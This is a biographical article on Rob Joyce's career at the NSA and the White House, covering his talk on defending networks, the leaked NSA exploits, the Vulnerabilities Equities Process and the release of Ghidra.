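# Rob Joyce: his career at the National Security Agency, in the White House and as an adviser

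## From engineer to head of the NSA's hacking unit, 1989 to 2017

Rob Joyce is an American engineer and cybersecurity official who spent 34 years at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and protecting the government's most sensitive networks. From 2013 to 2017 he ran the unit that broke into foreign computers. He then coordinated cybersecurity policy in the White House, returned to the NSA, and retired in 2024 as its Director of Cybersecurity. He now advises companies, including OpenAI.

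The NSA has two missions, and Joyce worked in both. Signals intelligence means intercepting communications or entering computer systems to learn what foreign governments and armed groups are doing. Information assurance, which the agency now calls cybersecurity, means protecting national security systems, the US government networks that carry classified information or serve military and intelligence work. The missions conflict because foreign targets and American offices often run the same software, so a flaw that lets the NSA into a foreign ministry's systems can also let anyone else who finds it into American ones.

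A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or method that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about, so no fix, or patch, exists. Once the maker issues a patch, the vulnerability is mainly a danger to people who have not installed the patch.

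### Education and early posts

Joyce earned a bachelor's degree in electrical and computer engineering from Clarkson University in 1989 and joined the NSA the same year. He earned a master's in electrical engineering from Johns Hopkins University in 1993. In 2001 he entered the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the career civil service, and before 2013 he was deputy director of the Information Assurance Directorate, then the NSA's defensive arm. These details come from official biographies, chiefly the one that accompanied his best-known talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), and a later one on the site of The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The two agree, but this is weak confirmation because they share whole sentences. The later biography also dates his three Presidential Rank Awards, an honour for senior civil servants, to 2006, 2011 and 2017.

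The same biographies mention only "various leadership positions" on the spying side. In June 2013 the intelligence historian Matthew Aid was more specific, listing technical posts in the NSA's commercial partnerships office and in Special Source Operations, the branch that collects communications from cables and telecom networks, and a job as associate deputy director for counterterrorism in the Signals Intelligence Directorate.

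Joyce has said little in public about these years. In CSIS's *A Conversation on Cybersecurity with NSA’s Rob Joyce*, an event at a Washington think tank, he recalled joining the agency straight out of college. According to his biography in Aspen Digital's *Rob Joyce* and a nearly identical passage on the site of his own company, Joyce Cyber, he developed technology to protect US classified networks and nuclear authorization codes. The claim is plausible, since protecting such codes would fit the NSA's defensive mission, but neither biography gives a date or describes his part, and he does not seem to have given his own account of the work.

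### Tailored Access Operations

In April 2013 Joyce moved from defence to offence as chief of Tailored Access Operations (TAO). The unit had been called that since the end of 2000, and according to 2013 press accounts it employed more than a thousand hackers, analysts and engineers. It broke into foreign networks to collect intelligence for policymakers and military commanders, which the NSA calls computer network exploitation.

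Most of what outsiders know about TAO's methods comes from leaked documents. Zetter (2016) noted in *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How to Keep Him Out of Your System* that the first leaks from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, appeared weeks after Joyce took over. One technique in the leaked papers, QUANTUM, relied on answering a target's request for a web page before the real website did. A router under NSA control copied the request and sent the copy to an NSA server, which sent back a false reply carrying an exploit for the target's browser. If that reply arrived first and the browser had the right flaw, the operators could install lasting spyware. According to other documents, TAO worked with the CIA and FBI to intercept laptops that people had ordered online, fit them with spyware and send them on.

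These papers largely describe the unit that Joyce inherited. Almost nothing is public from the American side about operations during his four years in charge, neither targets nor failures, and his biographies give only the dates and the function. Joyce himself gave the fullest account of how his people worked.

### The Enigma talk

On January 27, 2016, Joyce spoke in San Francisco at the first Enigma conference, organized by the computing association USENIX. He admitted that it felt "very strange" to be on a stage. He explained how to keep people like him out, dividing an intrusion into six phases: reconnaissance, initial exploitation, establishing persistence, installing tools, moving laterally, and collecting and removing the data. The talk was news because the head of TAO was using these phases to describe his own work. The phases themselves were not new, and TechBeacon pointed out how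 closely they resembled the "kill chain" of the defence company Lockheed Martin, a standard list of the steps in an attack.

According to The Register's *NSA’s top hacking boss explains how to protect your network* (2016), Joyce's teams studied a target electronically and sometimes physically to learn who the key people were, which email accounts mattered and how far the network reached. They then watched until an opening appeared. "We'll poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in," Joyce said. The opening might be an employee's own laptop, on which their children had installed games, or the controller of the heating system. Even a brief opening could be enough. Joyce warned against giving a supplier remote access over a weekend to repair a device, because a patient attacker is waiting for such a chance.

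Joyce advised defenders to know their networks as well as an attacker will, because an intruder learns which technologies are actually running, not just which ones the owners meant to use. He told them to list every device, shut down unused services and pay testers to attack the network. They were then to fix everything the testers found, even if it was only three odd failures in a hundred checks. NSA testers who went back to a network after two years had found the problems from their first report still there.

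**Initial exploitation.** Attackers get in through malicious email attachments, infected websites, or USB sticks, which can reach even a machine with no network connection. They also use known flaws that the owner has not patched. Joyce wanted patching to be automatic, and Kandek (2016), in *What is the Apex Predator Doing to Get Your Information?*, quoted him calling slow patching an "inexcusable practice". He also thought a network should not depend on its users to recognize a bad link. eWeek reported him saying that even experts sometimes get it wrong. He recommended software that blocks common exploit techniques, such as EMET, a Microsoft toolkit of the time.

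**Persistence.** To keep access after the computer restarts, an attacker sets malicious code to start automatically or hides it inside a program that the owner trusts. Joyce recommended application whitelisting, which allows a machine to run only the programs on an approved list.

Intruders first install a small tool that prepares the system for larger ones. Ordinary antivirus software compares files with the signatures of known malware, so it misses code written for a single target. Joyce advised adding reputation services, which check whether a file or web domain has been seen before, because one with no history is suspect.

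"Rarely do you land where you need to be," Joyce said, in a passage that Ferran (2016) quoted at length in *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit*. The intruder has to move laterally, from the first machine to the one that holds the data, and the best way to do that is with a network administrator's login. Attackers look for passwords that programmers have written into scripts, and for old protocols that send passwords unencrypted. Markman, in *Fast-Forward*, a summary of the video, noted Joyce's emphasis on "pass the hash" attacks, in which the intruder steals the scrambled form of a password and logs in with that, without learning the password itself.

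Joyce recommended defending against all this with two-factor login, limited privileges for each account, monitoring for unusual account behavior, and segmentation, which means dividing the network so that access to one part does not give access to the next. He said few things frustrated his staff more than knowing where the data was and being unable to reach it.

Once an intruder is collecting and removing data, prevention has failed and the defender can only try to notice. Zetter wrote that the NSA's nightmares included an "out-of-band" tap, which records traffic from outside the network's ordinary channels, together with an administrator who actually reads the logs. The defender can later use this record to see what the intruder did and remove the malware.

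Zero-days hardly figure in this account, although many people imagine that states depend on them to break into networks. Joyce said that in a large network "persistence and focus will get you in" without one, by routes that are "easier, less risky, and quite often more productive". Kandek gave part of the reason: known flaws come with documentation and sample exploit code, which save the attacker much of the work. An attacker can also lose a zero-day by using it, because a defender who catches it can report it to the maker.

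Joyce added that the NSA had very few zero-days and that an outside committee weighed when to tell manufacturers about them. He later helped rewrite the rules for that process. Outsiders could not check how many zero-days the agency had. His general point is easier to accept, since it matches what defenders find after break-ins, but it concerns large, untidy networks. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, used four zero-days against a small, isolated target.

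An invented example shows how to combine this advice. An engineering firm of 200 people wants to protect its turbine designs. The network manager lists every connected device and finds that a ventilation controller installed by a contractor is on the same network as the design server. She moves the controller to a separate network segment, deletes an administrator's password from an old backup script, and limits access to the design server to the twelve engineers who need it.

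A month later an accountant opens a malicious attachment. The laptop is fully patched, so a known exploit would fail, but suppose this one is a zero-day and works. Whitelisting blocks the attacker's own programs, so he misuses an approved one. He now controls the laptop, but it holds no administrator's password and cannot reach the designs. When he tries the design server anyway, the log shows a machine from accounts trying to connect for the first time. The manager reads the log that morning and disconnects the laptop, so the attacker has gained access to only one computer and perhaps some invoices.

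### Why he spoke, and who used the talk

Some listeners distrusted the speaker. Charlie Miller, a well-known security researcher who had once worked at the NSA, asked on Twitter whether people would trust what their boss's boss said about the subject. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier thought the advice good and unsurprising, and wondered why the NSA wanted it heard. In *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* (Schneier, 2016), he guessed that the agency believed it was skilled enough to get past these defences anyway, while Russian and Chinese hackers would have a harder time. He added that this might instead be what the NSA wanted people to believe.

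During questions, Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the conflict between the NSA's missions. He asked how the agency hoped to regain trust after reports that it had undermined the security of American systems. Joyce replied that inside the NSA "defense wins", "hands-down". He had held senior posts in both missions and was in a position to know, but he gave no example of the agency giving up an intelligence source to protect the public.

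In 2026 Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber operations and former White House adviser on AI, recalled on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Mythos and National Power* that he had used the talk as the basis for a paper "in 2019 or 2020". The paper was about where AI could help an attacker, and its conclusion, as he remembered it, was that in theory AI could help at every step.

He probably meant *Automating Cyber Attacks* (2020), by Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, which examines phase by phase what machine learning would add to an attack. He may instead have meant a research agenda that Buchanan published in May 2020 and that CSET, his research centre at Georgetown University, summarized. The link to Joyce depends on Buchanan's memory. The endnotes of *Automating Cyber Attacks* credit Lockheed Martin's researchers for the kill chain and do not cite the talk.

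The 2020 findings were also more guarded than his recollection. Buchanan and colleagues expected machine learning to help with deceptive emails, finding vulnerabilities and evading defences. They judged that most attackers had no obvious need for it, and that it would not fundamentally alter the kill chain in the near to medium term. By 2026 Buchanan thought that Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had made the case for AI's usefulness throughout an attack "far more robust". He disclosed that he advises Anthropic.

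### The stolen tools

In August 2016, seven months after the talk, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish hacking tools that it said it had stolen from the "Equation Group", the Russian security company Kaspersky's name for a very capable team of hackers that researchers link to TAO. Kaspersky compared the code with its earlier samples and concluded that the tools were genuine. One of them, EXTRABACON, attacked firewalls made by the American company Cisco through a flaw that was still a zero-day when the tools leaked. The newest files in the release dated from 2013, so the NSA had apparently been able to use the flaw for about three years while Cisco's customers had no fix. Joyce's statement that the agency held few zero-days could still be true, but the leak shows how much a single one can matter.

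The most damaging release came later, in April 2017, when the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many machines did not have it. On May 12, the WannaCry ransomware began using EternalBlue to spread between computers without human help, locking files and demanding ransom. The US government later tied the hackers behind it to North Korea. The attack hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across Britain. Estimates of the cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion.

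NotPetya followed on June 27. Russian attackers planted it in the automatic updates of a tax program that businesses all over Ukraine used. Once inside a network, it spread with EternalBlue and a password-stealing tool, and it destroyed data far beyond Ukraine. Buchanan has said that NotPetya probably caused more than $10 billion in damage and was probably the most costly destructive cyberattack in history. Both outbreaks used an NSA exploit, and both supported what Joyce had said at Enigma about slow patching and lateral movement.

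It is hard to say how much responsibility Joyce bears for this. He ran TAO from April 2013, and the dates on the files suggest that somebody copied them during or after his first months in charge. A TAO developer, Nghia Pho, later pleaded guilty to taking classified material home between 2010 and 2015, a period that includes two years of Joyce's tenure. As chief, Joyce was answerable in a general way for his unit's security, but the public record does not establish who the Shadow Brokers were, how they got the tools, or whether the lapse happened inside TAO, and it contains no finding of fault against him. His part in any decision to keep the Windows flaw secret is also unknown. He had left for the White House by the time EternalBlue came out.

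### China's accusation

The leaked tools later featured in a Chinese accusation that named Joyce. On September 5, 2022, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the security company Qihoo 360 alleged that TAO had hacked Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does extensive military research. They said the attacks involved 41 hacking tools and were directly carried out by 13 people. A pro-Beijing account in Mammoth Times added that the head of TAO had been directly involved in commanding them.

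The Chinese report included a profile of Joyce, according to The Record's *Beijing rebukes U.S. over alleged cyberattack on Chinese university*. He had left TAO five years earlier and was by then the NSA's Director of Cybersecurity. Naming him is not evidence that he ordered anything, since his years as TAO's chief were already public.

The technical case is more detailed than the personal one. SecurityWeek's *How China Pinned University Cyberattacks on NSA Hackers* summarizes the researcher Lina Lau's review of several Chinese reports. According to those reports, the intruders used American English keyboards, typed commands on American working days and stopped for Memorial Day and Independence Day. One of them ran a script with the wrong settings, and the error message revealed a directory name that the Chinese investigators associated with TAO. Of the 41 tools, 16 matched TAO kits that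 the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Lau cautioned that no independent source had verified the claims.

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher who had questioned Joyce from the floor at Enigma about how governments identify attackers, complained that Chinese companies kept presenting old NSA-linked malware as fresh news, and said the targets looked perfectly legitimate for a spy agency. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022) similarly noted that one of the tools was more than ten years old and had been public for more than five. That matters for the attribution because anyone could have picked up the leaked tools after the Shadow Brokers published them. A match with TAO's tools is therefore much better evidence of NSA involvement in an intrusion before August 2016 than in a later one.

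## White House coordinator, then NSA adviser and liaison in London, 2017 to 2021

Joyce moved from TAO to the White House in March 2017, recruited by Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser. Bossert confirmed the rumored appointment to a Washington audience on March 15, The Washington Times (2017) reported. Michael Daniel, who had been coordinator under President Obama, praised the choice in Nextgov's *NSA vet Rob Joyce to lead cyber at White House* (2017).

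Joyce's post was Cybersecurity Coordinator on the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and defence policy. The coordinator commanded no agency but led the writing of national strategy and, according to Segal (2018) in *Cyber week review*, mediated disputes between the many agencies with a stake in cyber policy. He also oversaw the Cyber Response Group, which brought those agencies together during an attack. According to Bing in *Bolton eliminates White House cybersecurity coordinator position*, the job included managing how the Pentagon carried out its defensive and offensive cyber operations.

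CBS News' *White House cybersecurity coordinator position eliminated* dates the post to Obama in 2009, while Bing dates it to George W. Bush. The Cipher Brief's *RIP Cyber Coordinator*, by a former White House official, largely explains the difference. President Clinton created a national coordinator in 1998, Bush's White House divided the work among several offices, and from 2009 a single office oversaw both offence and defence. Joyce took over that single office, reporting to Bossert.

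### Executive Order 13800

On May 11, 2017, Trump signed *Executive Order 13800*, which made federal agency heads answerable to him for the security of their networks. Agencies had to start using the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework, a guide to managing risk that the government had until then mainly urged on private companies. Each agency head had 90 days to report which risks the agency had chosen to accept, including known flaws it had not fixed. The Department of Homeland Security and the White House budget office judged whether those choices were acceptable and had another 60 days to send Trump a plan. For national security systems, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence did this work instead.

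The rest of the order mostly commissioned studies. Officials had 90 days to assess how long a cyberattack could cut off electricity and to list options for deterring foreign hackers. They had 180 days to say how the government could help the companies whose failure would be catastrophic, and a year to finish a report on botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that an attacker controls.

In May 2018 the budget office published an assessment that rated 71 of 96 agencies as at risk or at high risk. The order had helped to identify the agencies' weaknesses but had not yet done much to fix them.

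Accounts differ on how much of the order was Joyce's work. CyberScoop's *A cybersecurity power struggle is brewing at the National Security Council* calls him instrumental in leading its development, while The Hill's *Staff changes upend White House cyber team* reports that Bossert was widely credited with crafting it. The dates favour The Hill's account. Technology Law Dispatch's *President Trump signs executive order on cybersecurity focusing on critical infrastructure* (2017) records that Trump postponed signing a similar order on February 1 and that another draft was circulating by February 10, weeks before Joyce arrived. The Congressional Research Service also found that the proposals echoed those of the Obama administration. Joyce probably helped finish a text that others had started, and then oversaw the work it required. The order's finding that known but unfixed flaws are among the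 government's highest risks matches what he had said at Enigma, but no public record shows that he wrote it.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Joyce more clearly influenced the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the procedure by which US agencies decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it for spying. In Washington, "equities" means the interests each agency has at stake. The government had kept most of the rules secret, which became harder to defend after criminals and hostile states used EternalBlue. On November 15, 2017, he released a new charter for the process.

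The charter is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose NSA researchers find a flaw in a router that a foreign ministry uses to connect its embassies. Several hundred American hospitals use the same router.

A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency that holds it notifies a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting knowledge of it. In this case the NSA recommends restriction because it wants to read the ministry's messages. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies, and they have five business days to claim a stake and say whether they agree. The CIA agrees, but Homeland Security disagrees because of the hospitals. Specialists from the agencies that disagree then have seven business days to find a solution.

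If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly, or sooner if the matter is urgent. The board includes ten departments and agencies: the budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice (including the FBI), Homeland Security, Energy, Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force) and Commerce.

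The board weighs four kinds of interest:

- **Defence.** How many people use the product, how likely is someone else to find the flaw, how much harm could they do, and would users actually install a patch?
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations.** What can the government learn or do with the flaw, and does it have another way to get the same result?
- **Commerce.** What happens to the government's relations with industry if people learn that it knew?
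- **International partnerships.** How would allies react?

In the router example, the hospitals are seriously exposed, and the NSA admits that it has a second route into the ministry. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. Suppose it votes to disclose. The NSA could contest the result before the NSC's more senior committees, but it accepts and tells the manufacturer about the flaw, within seven business days if possible. If the board had voted to keep the flaw secret, it would have had to reconsider that decision every year until the flaw became public or somebody fixed it.

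This process has exceptions. An agency may be unable to disclose a flaw because of an agreement with a foreign government or a private company, such as a non-disclosure agreement with the firm that sold it the exploit. Some sensitive operations, detailed in a classified annex, are also exempt. The agency must report such flaws to the board's chair, but the other members do not get the usual vote. If the NSA had bought the router exploit under a contract that forbade disclosure, Homeland Security might never have had the chance to speak for the hospitals. The charter also excludes some weaknesses that attackers routinely use, such as badly configured devices and products designed without any security. That exclusion matters less, since the manufacturer usually has nothing to patch.

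Joyce made his case for the charter in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, an essay he published the same day. He wanted Americans to know who took part in these decisions and what they considered, so that the public would have confidence in the process. He considered it irresponsible to keep every flaw secret, as many countries did, but thought that disclosing them all was "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because adversaries would go on using theirs. He also doubted that American disclosures would fix the particular flaws that other states had found.

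That last argument considers only the chance that two countries discover the same flaw independently. Even a flaw that no rival would have found can do harm if somebody steals the exploit for it, as happened when EternalBlue was taken from the NSA. Joyce did write that the government must guard its vulnerabilities as carefully as the military guards its weapons, which was an awkward standard for the NSA in 2017 because of that theft.

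Many critics of the old secrecy welcomed the release. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, thanked Joyce and his staff for the rewrite. The security writer Adam Shostack, in the Shostack + Friends Blog, called publication a very positive step. He had complained that people without a security clearance had to take the word of those who ran the process that it worked. The charter met only part of that complaint, because it described the procedure but left the individual decisions secret. A president can rewrite an internal policy without asking Congress, and Just Security's *What the White House Needs to Disclose about its Process* had argued a few weeks earlier that the process needed a law and not just an internal review.

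Joyce expected the most common accusation. He predicted articles with "breathless claims of 'massive stockpiles'" and wrote that annual reports would prove them wrong. Congress made annual reporting a legal requirement in 2019, after he had left the White House. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the first public numbers in its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal year 2023. Of those, 29 were new to the process and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years, so repeat reviews do sometimes lead to disclosure. The government did not know how many of the 39 had since been patched.

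The report does not give the number of flaws the government kept, as Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* pointed out. That number would settle the argument, because the 39 disclosures could be nearly everything agencies found or only a small part of it. Joyce may have been right about the stockpile, but the reports he promised have not shown it.

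### Blaming North Korea and Russia

Two of the best-known public attributions of cyberattacks to foreign states came while Joyce was at the White House. In December 2017 Bossert blamed North Korea for WannaCry at a White House briefing. On February 15, 2018, the White House followed Britain in blaming the Russian military for NotPetya. Its statement called the attack part of the Kremlin's effort to destabilize Ukraine, according to *White House blames Russia for 'reckless' NotPetya cyber attack* (Volz and Young, 2018). The Americans also threatened "international consequences", which the other governments' statements did not, according to CFR's *Cyber week review* (2018). In March the Treasury imposed sanctions on Russian organizations and officials, citing NotPetya among its reasons.

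The short public statements gave outsiders little to check. Prosecutors provided more detail in 2018, when they charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry, and in 2020, when they charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks.

Joyce's part is hard to separate from Bossert's. The Hill reported that the two worked with foreign governments on public attributions, but Joyce made neither announcement, and there is no public account of what he contributed to the evidence. He defended the policy at a conference that winter, saying that the attacks of 2017 had required the administration to be on the "balls of our feet". HSToday reported his view that the administration would not wait for international consensus in every case.

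Joyce played his most visible part in an attribution on April 16, 2018, when the United States and Britain accused Russia of breaking into routers around the world. The intruders could use the routers to spy on traffic and perhaps to prepare later attacks. "We are going to push back," Joyce told reporters on a call. Hours later, he announced that he was leaving the White House.

### Departure and the end of the post

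In October 2017 Joyce became acting deputy homeland security adviser while remaining coordinator, which added terrorism, health emergencies and natural disasters to his work. That month the White House cited executive privilege in refusing to let him testify before the Senate Armed Services Committee, and senators briefly discussed a subpoena.

John Bolton started as national security adviser on April 9, 2018. Bossert resigned the next day, reportedly at Bolton's request, and Joyce became acting Homeland Security Advisor, according to FCW's *Bossert out as homeland security adviser* (2018). According to his biography on The Cipher Brief's site, Joyce served six months as acting deputy and one month as acting adviser. He left the White House on May 11, which is consistent with one month as acting adviser.

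The official explanation was that his loan from the NSA had ended. A White House official said he was "three months past his detail of a year", according to Connecticut Public's *After Detailing Russian Hack, White House Cyber 'Czar' Announces Departure* (2018). But Bossert had announced the appointment only 13 months earlier, so Joyce was about one month over. Still, he was a career NSA employee on a temporary assignment, and his return needs no special explanation. In his statement he called the job "a tremendous opportunity" and did not complain about anyone.

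Four officials told CyberScoop that Joyce left largely because Bolton's team had no plan for cybersecurity. They also said that Joshua Steinman, a more junior NSC official, had been disparaging Joyce's work in the hope of a promotion. Politico, as quoted in The Week's *John Bolton is reportedly scrapping the White House cybersecurity chief position*, also reported that frustration with Bolton's team was part of the reason. Two current and former officials later told The Daily Beast they thought Steinman had helped persuade Bolton to push out Bossert and Joyce. One called it a "quiet coup", while the other thought Steinman had mostly been lobbying Bolton for a bigger role.

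These accounts rely on unnamed people, several of whom plainly admired Joyce and disliked Steinman, but they come from more than one newsroom and do not contradict the official version. The end of his White House detail explains why Joyce could leave without a quarrel, but not why he chose that week, six days after his boss had gone. Frustration with Bolton's team probably influenced the timing, though Joyce did not confirm this in his statement.

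The NSC abolished the post on May 15, four days after Joyce left. The Week's *The White House has officially eliminated its top cybersecurity policy position* quoted an email in which a Bolton aide called this "eliminating another layer of bureaucracy". An NSC spokesman argued that the two remaining senior cyber directors, Steinman and Grant Schneider, sat near each other and could coordinate in real time.

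The two men sat near each other, but neither had authority over the other. The FDD (2018), a Washington think tank, objected that nobody now led the cross-agency response to a cyberattack, and that Schneider was also acting chief information security officer for the whole federal government. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said the coordinator had been the only official whose job was to coordinate a response from the entire government. *RIP Cyber Coordinator* predicted that the president or his successor would reverse the decision.

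Congress did so in January 2021, creating a National Cyber Director whom the Senate must confirm. *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee* (Starks, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became acting National Cyber Director in November 2026, pending Senate confirmation of Davies, a former Pentagon chief information officer.

### Back at the NSA

Joyce returned to the NSA as senior adviser to its director for cybersecurity strategy. By then he was speaking in public more often, sometimes on light subjects. In January 2018, while still at the White House, he had given a talk at the ShmooCon hacker conference on building absurd Christmas light shows, a hobby of his.

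That August he spoke about the threat from foreign states at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. He called cybersecurity a "team sport" in which the NSA needed the audience's help. Relations between hackers and the agency had been poor since the Snowden leaks, which made his invitation to cooperate newsworthy.

He developed the argument about foreign states in later talks. In CyberScoop's *NSA's Joyce outlines how U.S. can disrupt and deter foreign hacking*, he described countries moving from "exploitation to disruption", from stealing information to using cyberattacks to impose their will. His examples included WannaCry, NotPetya and Russia's interference in the 2016 election. He complained that responses often came after the damage was done, if at all. The examples show that states had become willing to cause harm openly, though they also continued to spy, as the router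 campaign had just demonstrated.

### Ghidra

On March 5, 2019, at the RSA security conference in San Francisco, Joyce presented Ghidra, a reverse-engineering tool that the NSA had developed for its own analysts and was now giving away. Reverse engineering a program means working out what it does without its source code.

Programmers write in languages that people can read, but they usually ship the program as machine code, a series of numbers that a processor executes. Ghidra first disassembles the machine code, translating the numbers into the processor's basic instructions. It then decompiles those instructions, reconstructing an approximation of the original program with its loops, conditions and functions. The programmer's comments and most names are gone, so the analyst has to work out what each part is for. A malware analyst might find a function that collects saved passwords and sends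 them to a server abroad. Someone looking for vulnerabilities might find a place where the program copies a user's input without checking its length.

Good tools for this were expensive. Vice reported that IDA, the leading one, cost between $879 and $3,944, and a researcher estimated that matching Ghidra's range of decompilers would cost $10,000 or more. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher known as MalwareTech, called the release a "total game changer" for people trying to enter the field. NSA (2019) gave cost as the reason for the release. The agency also hoped that outsiders would report bugs and contribute improvements, and NSA (2023) said it had adopted some of their code. By then the public had downloaded Ghidra more than a million times, and many colleges taught with it.

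The agency gave up fairly little secrecy by releasing Ghidra, because WikiLeaks had already revealed the tool's existence in 2017 through leaked CIA documents. Attackers could already buy or pirate rival tools. A free one helped them too, but it made more difference to students and small security teams that had no such tool.

Help Net Security predicted in *NSA unveils Ghidra reverse engineering tool at RSA Conference 2019* (2019) that many people would install Ghidra on a spare computer, in case the NSA had hidden a backdoor (a secret way in). Joyce answered that this was "the last community" to which anyone would want to release a tool with a backdoor. The people downloading Ghidra took suspicious programs apart for a living, and being caught would have seriously harmed the NSA.

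Within about a day of Ghidra's release, Matthew Hickey, a British security researcher, found a security flaw. When a user ran Ghidra in debug mode, it opened a network port through which an outsider could run code on the machine. The mode was off by default, and Hickey's fix changed one line so that only the user's own computer could connect. The NSA said the open port was there to let teams work together, but Hickey replied that a different port did that. The flaw looks like carelessness, since one so easy to find would make a poor backdoor. Its discovery also gave some support to Joyce's argument, because outsiders had found the weakness quickly. They could examine the tool more thoroughly from April, when the agency published the full source code.

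### London

Joyce next became Special US Liaison Officer in London, the NSA's senior representative in Britain. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s. Sources quoted by CNN called the London post the NSA's most important overseas job.

Accounts differ on when Joyce started in London. Dark Reading's *NSA Appoints Rob Joyce as Cyber Director* (2021) places him there from 2018, while others give April or July 2019. The 2018 date probably comes from early news of his selection. In July 2018, Inside Cybersecurity's *Former cyber coordinator Joyce will take NSA post in London* (2018) relayed CNN's report that the appointment was "still working its way through the system". The CyberWire's *RSAC 2019* (2019) still described him as the NSA director's senior adviser in March 2019, as did the programme for a British government conference in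 Glasgow that April, according to Computer Weekly's *Global intelligence agencies share UK stage for first time* (2019). If these job titles were right, he cannot have been in the post since 2018, and July 2019 fits them best.

Almost nothing is public about what he did in London. The consulting firm Beacon Global Strategies later described him in a biography as "the key interlocutor to UK intelligence and cyber leadership", which describes the role more than his work in it. He held the post until the NSA chose him to lead its Cybersecurity Directorate in January 2021.

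## Director of Cybersecurity at the NSA, 2021 to 2024

The NSA named Joyce its Director of Cybersecurity in January 2021. MeriTalk reported that he replaced Anne Neuberger, who was leaving for a senior cyber post in the Biden White House. Joyce, who had explained at Enigma five years earlier how his own hackers got into networks, was now in charge of defending against other countries' hackers.

The NSA had created the Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019 by combining its work on threat intelligence, vulnerabilities, encryption and defensive operations. It wanted the directorate to deal more openly with outsiders than the agency had before.

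The directorate's first responsibility was national security systems. It also protected the Defense Department and the defence industrial base, the companies that design, build and maintain the military's equipment. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, was mainly responsible for civilian agencies and critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The directorate also produced the encryption keys and codes for military radios, satellites and nuclear command and control. In 2022 its teams tested or searched 27 government networks and platforms for weaknesses and intruders.

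Joyce's second title was deputy national manager for national security systems. A 1990 presidential directive makes the NSA's director, then General Paul Nakasone, the national manager. The role exists because more than 50 departments and agencies own most of these systems and need common security rules. In January 2022 President Biden's National Security Memorandum 8 gave the national manager new powers to require an agency to fix a flaw that foreign hackers were exploiting, or to adopt a proven protection such as multifactor login. By the end of that year the NSA had issued nearly two dozen directives and memoranda under these powers. Joyce called Biden's memorandum a "game-changer". Nakasone held the legal authority, and the public record does not show how the two men divided the work.

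### The Cybersecurity Collaboration Center

Companies run most of the networks that foreign hackers attack, but they usually can't act on classified information. Even if an executive has a security clearance, the engineers who would block the attack often don't. To address this, the NSA opened the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center in late 2020 in a business park outside the agency's fence. Joyce became director shortly afterward and expanded the center.

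At CSIS in April 2023, Joyce said the NSA used to pass warnings to companies through intermediaries, but now paired one of its analysts with one from the company to work on the threat together. This was possible, he said, because "What we know is not nearly as secret as how we know it."

Suppose the NSA intercepts a foreign spy agency's messages and learns the address of a server the spies use to control their malware. The interception has to stay secret, but the address alone reveals little about it, so an NSA analyst shares the address with a cloud company. An analyst there searches the company's traffic and finds three more servers behaving the same way. The company blocks all four and tells the NSA about the other three, which gives the agency new leads abroad.

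Smaller military contractors could also get free security services from the center. One filtered the domain name system, which computers use to look up website addresses, and blocked requests for sites listed as malicious or suspicious. Another scanned a contractor's internet-facing equipment and identified which flaws to fix first, based partly on what foreign hackers were exploiting at the time. Contractors could also receive unpublished NSA intelligence.

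The agency's yearly reviews show rapid growth:

| Review | Partners of the center | Contractors using its services |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2021 | more than 110, up from fewer than 10 | 40 (domain filtering only) |
| NSA, 2022 | more than 300 | more than 150 |
| NSA, 2023 | more than 750 | more than 600 |

These are the agency's own figures, and they are rough. The 750 partners include government bodies as well as companies. The NSA described the last rise in enrolment as almost 400 percent, but a rise from 150 to 600 is 300 percent. The 2023 review says in one place that the domain filter had blocked 10 billion requests and in another that it had blocked 1 billion. Only 20 million of those blocks came from the NSA's own intelligence, so commercial lists accounted for at least 98 percent. The 20 million may still be the most valuable, because the agency says nobody would otherwise have caught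 those requests.

The numbers also look small compared with the size of the industry. Joyce told the CSIS audience that about 30,000 contractors had access to classified material and about 300,000 firms supplied the military. He admitted that the center could not reach them one by one, so he planned to work with the large technology and security companies whose products protect everyone else. In one such effort, the NSA and the software company Citrix exposed a Chinese campaign against contractors and released a patch. Outside researchers found that the number of vulnerable servers fell by almost 25 percent within days.

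### The Microsoft Exchange flaws

The directorate's best-known disclosure came three months after Joyce's appointment. On March 2, 2021, Microsoft revealed that suspected Chinese spies had been stealing email through flaws in Exchange Server, its email software. Criminals rushed to use the same flaws, which reportedly left tens of thousands of American businesses and local governments open to attack.

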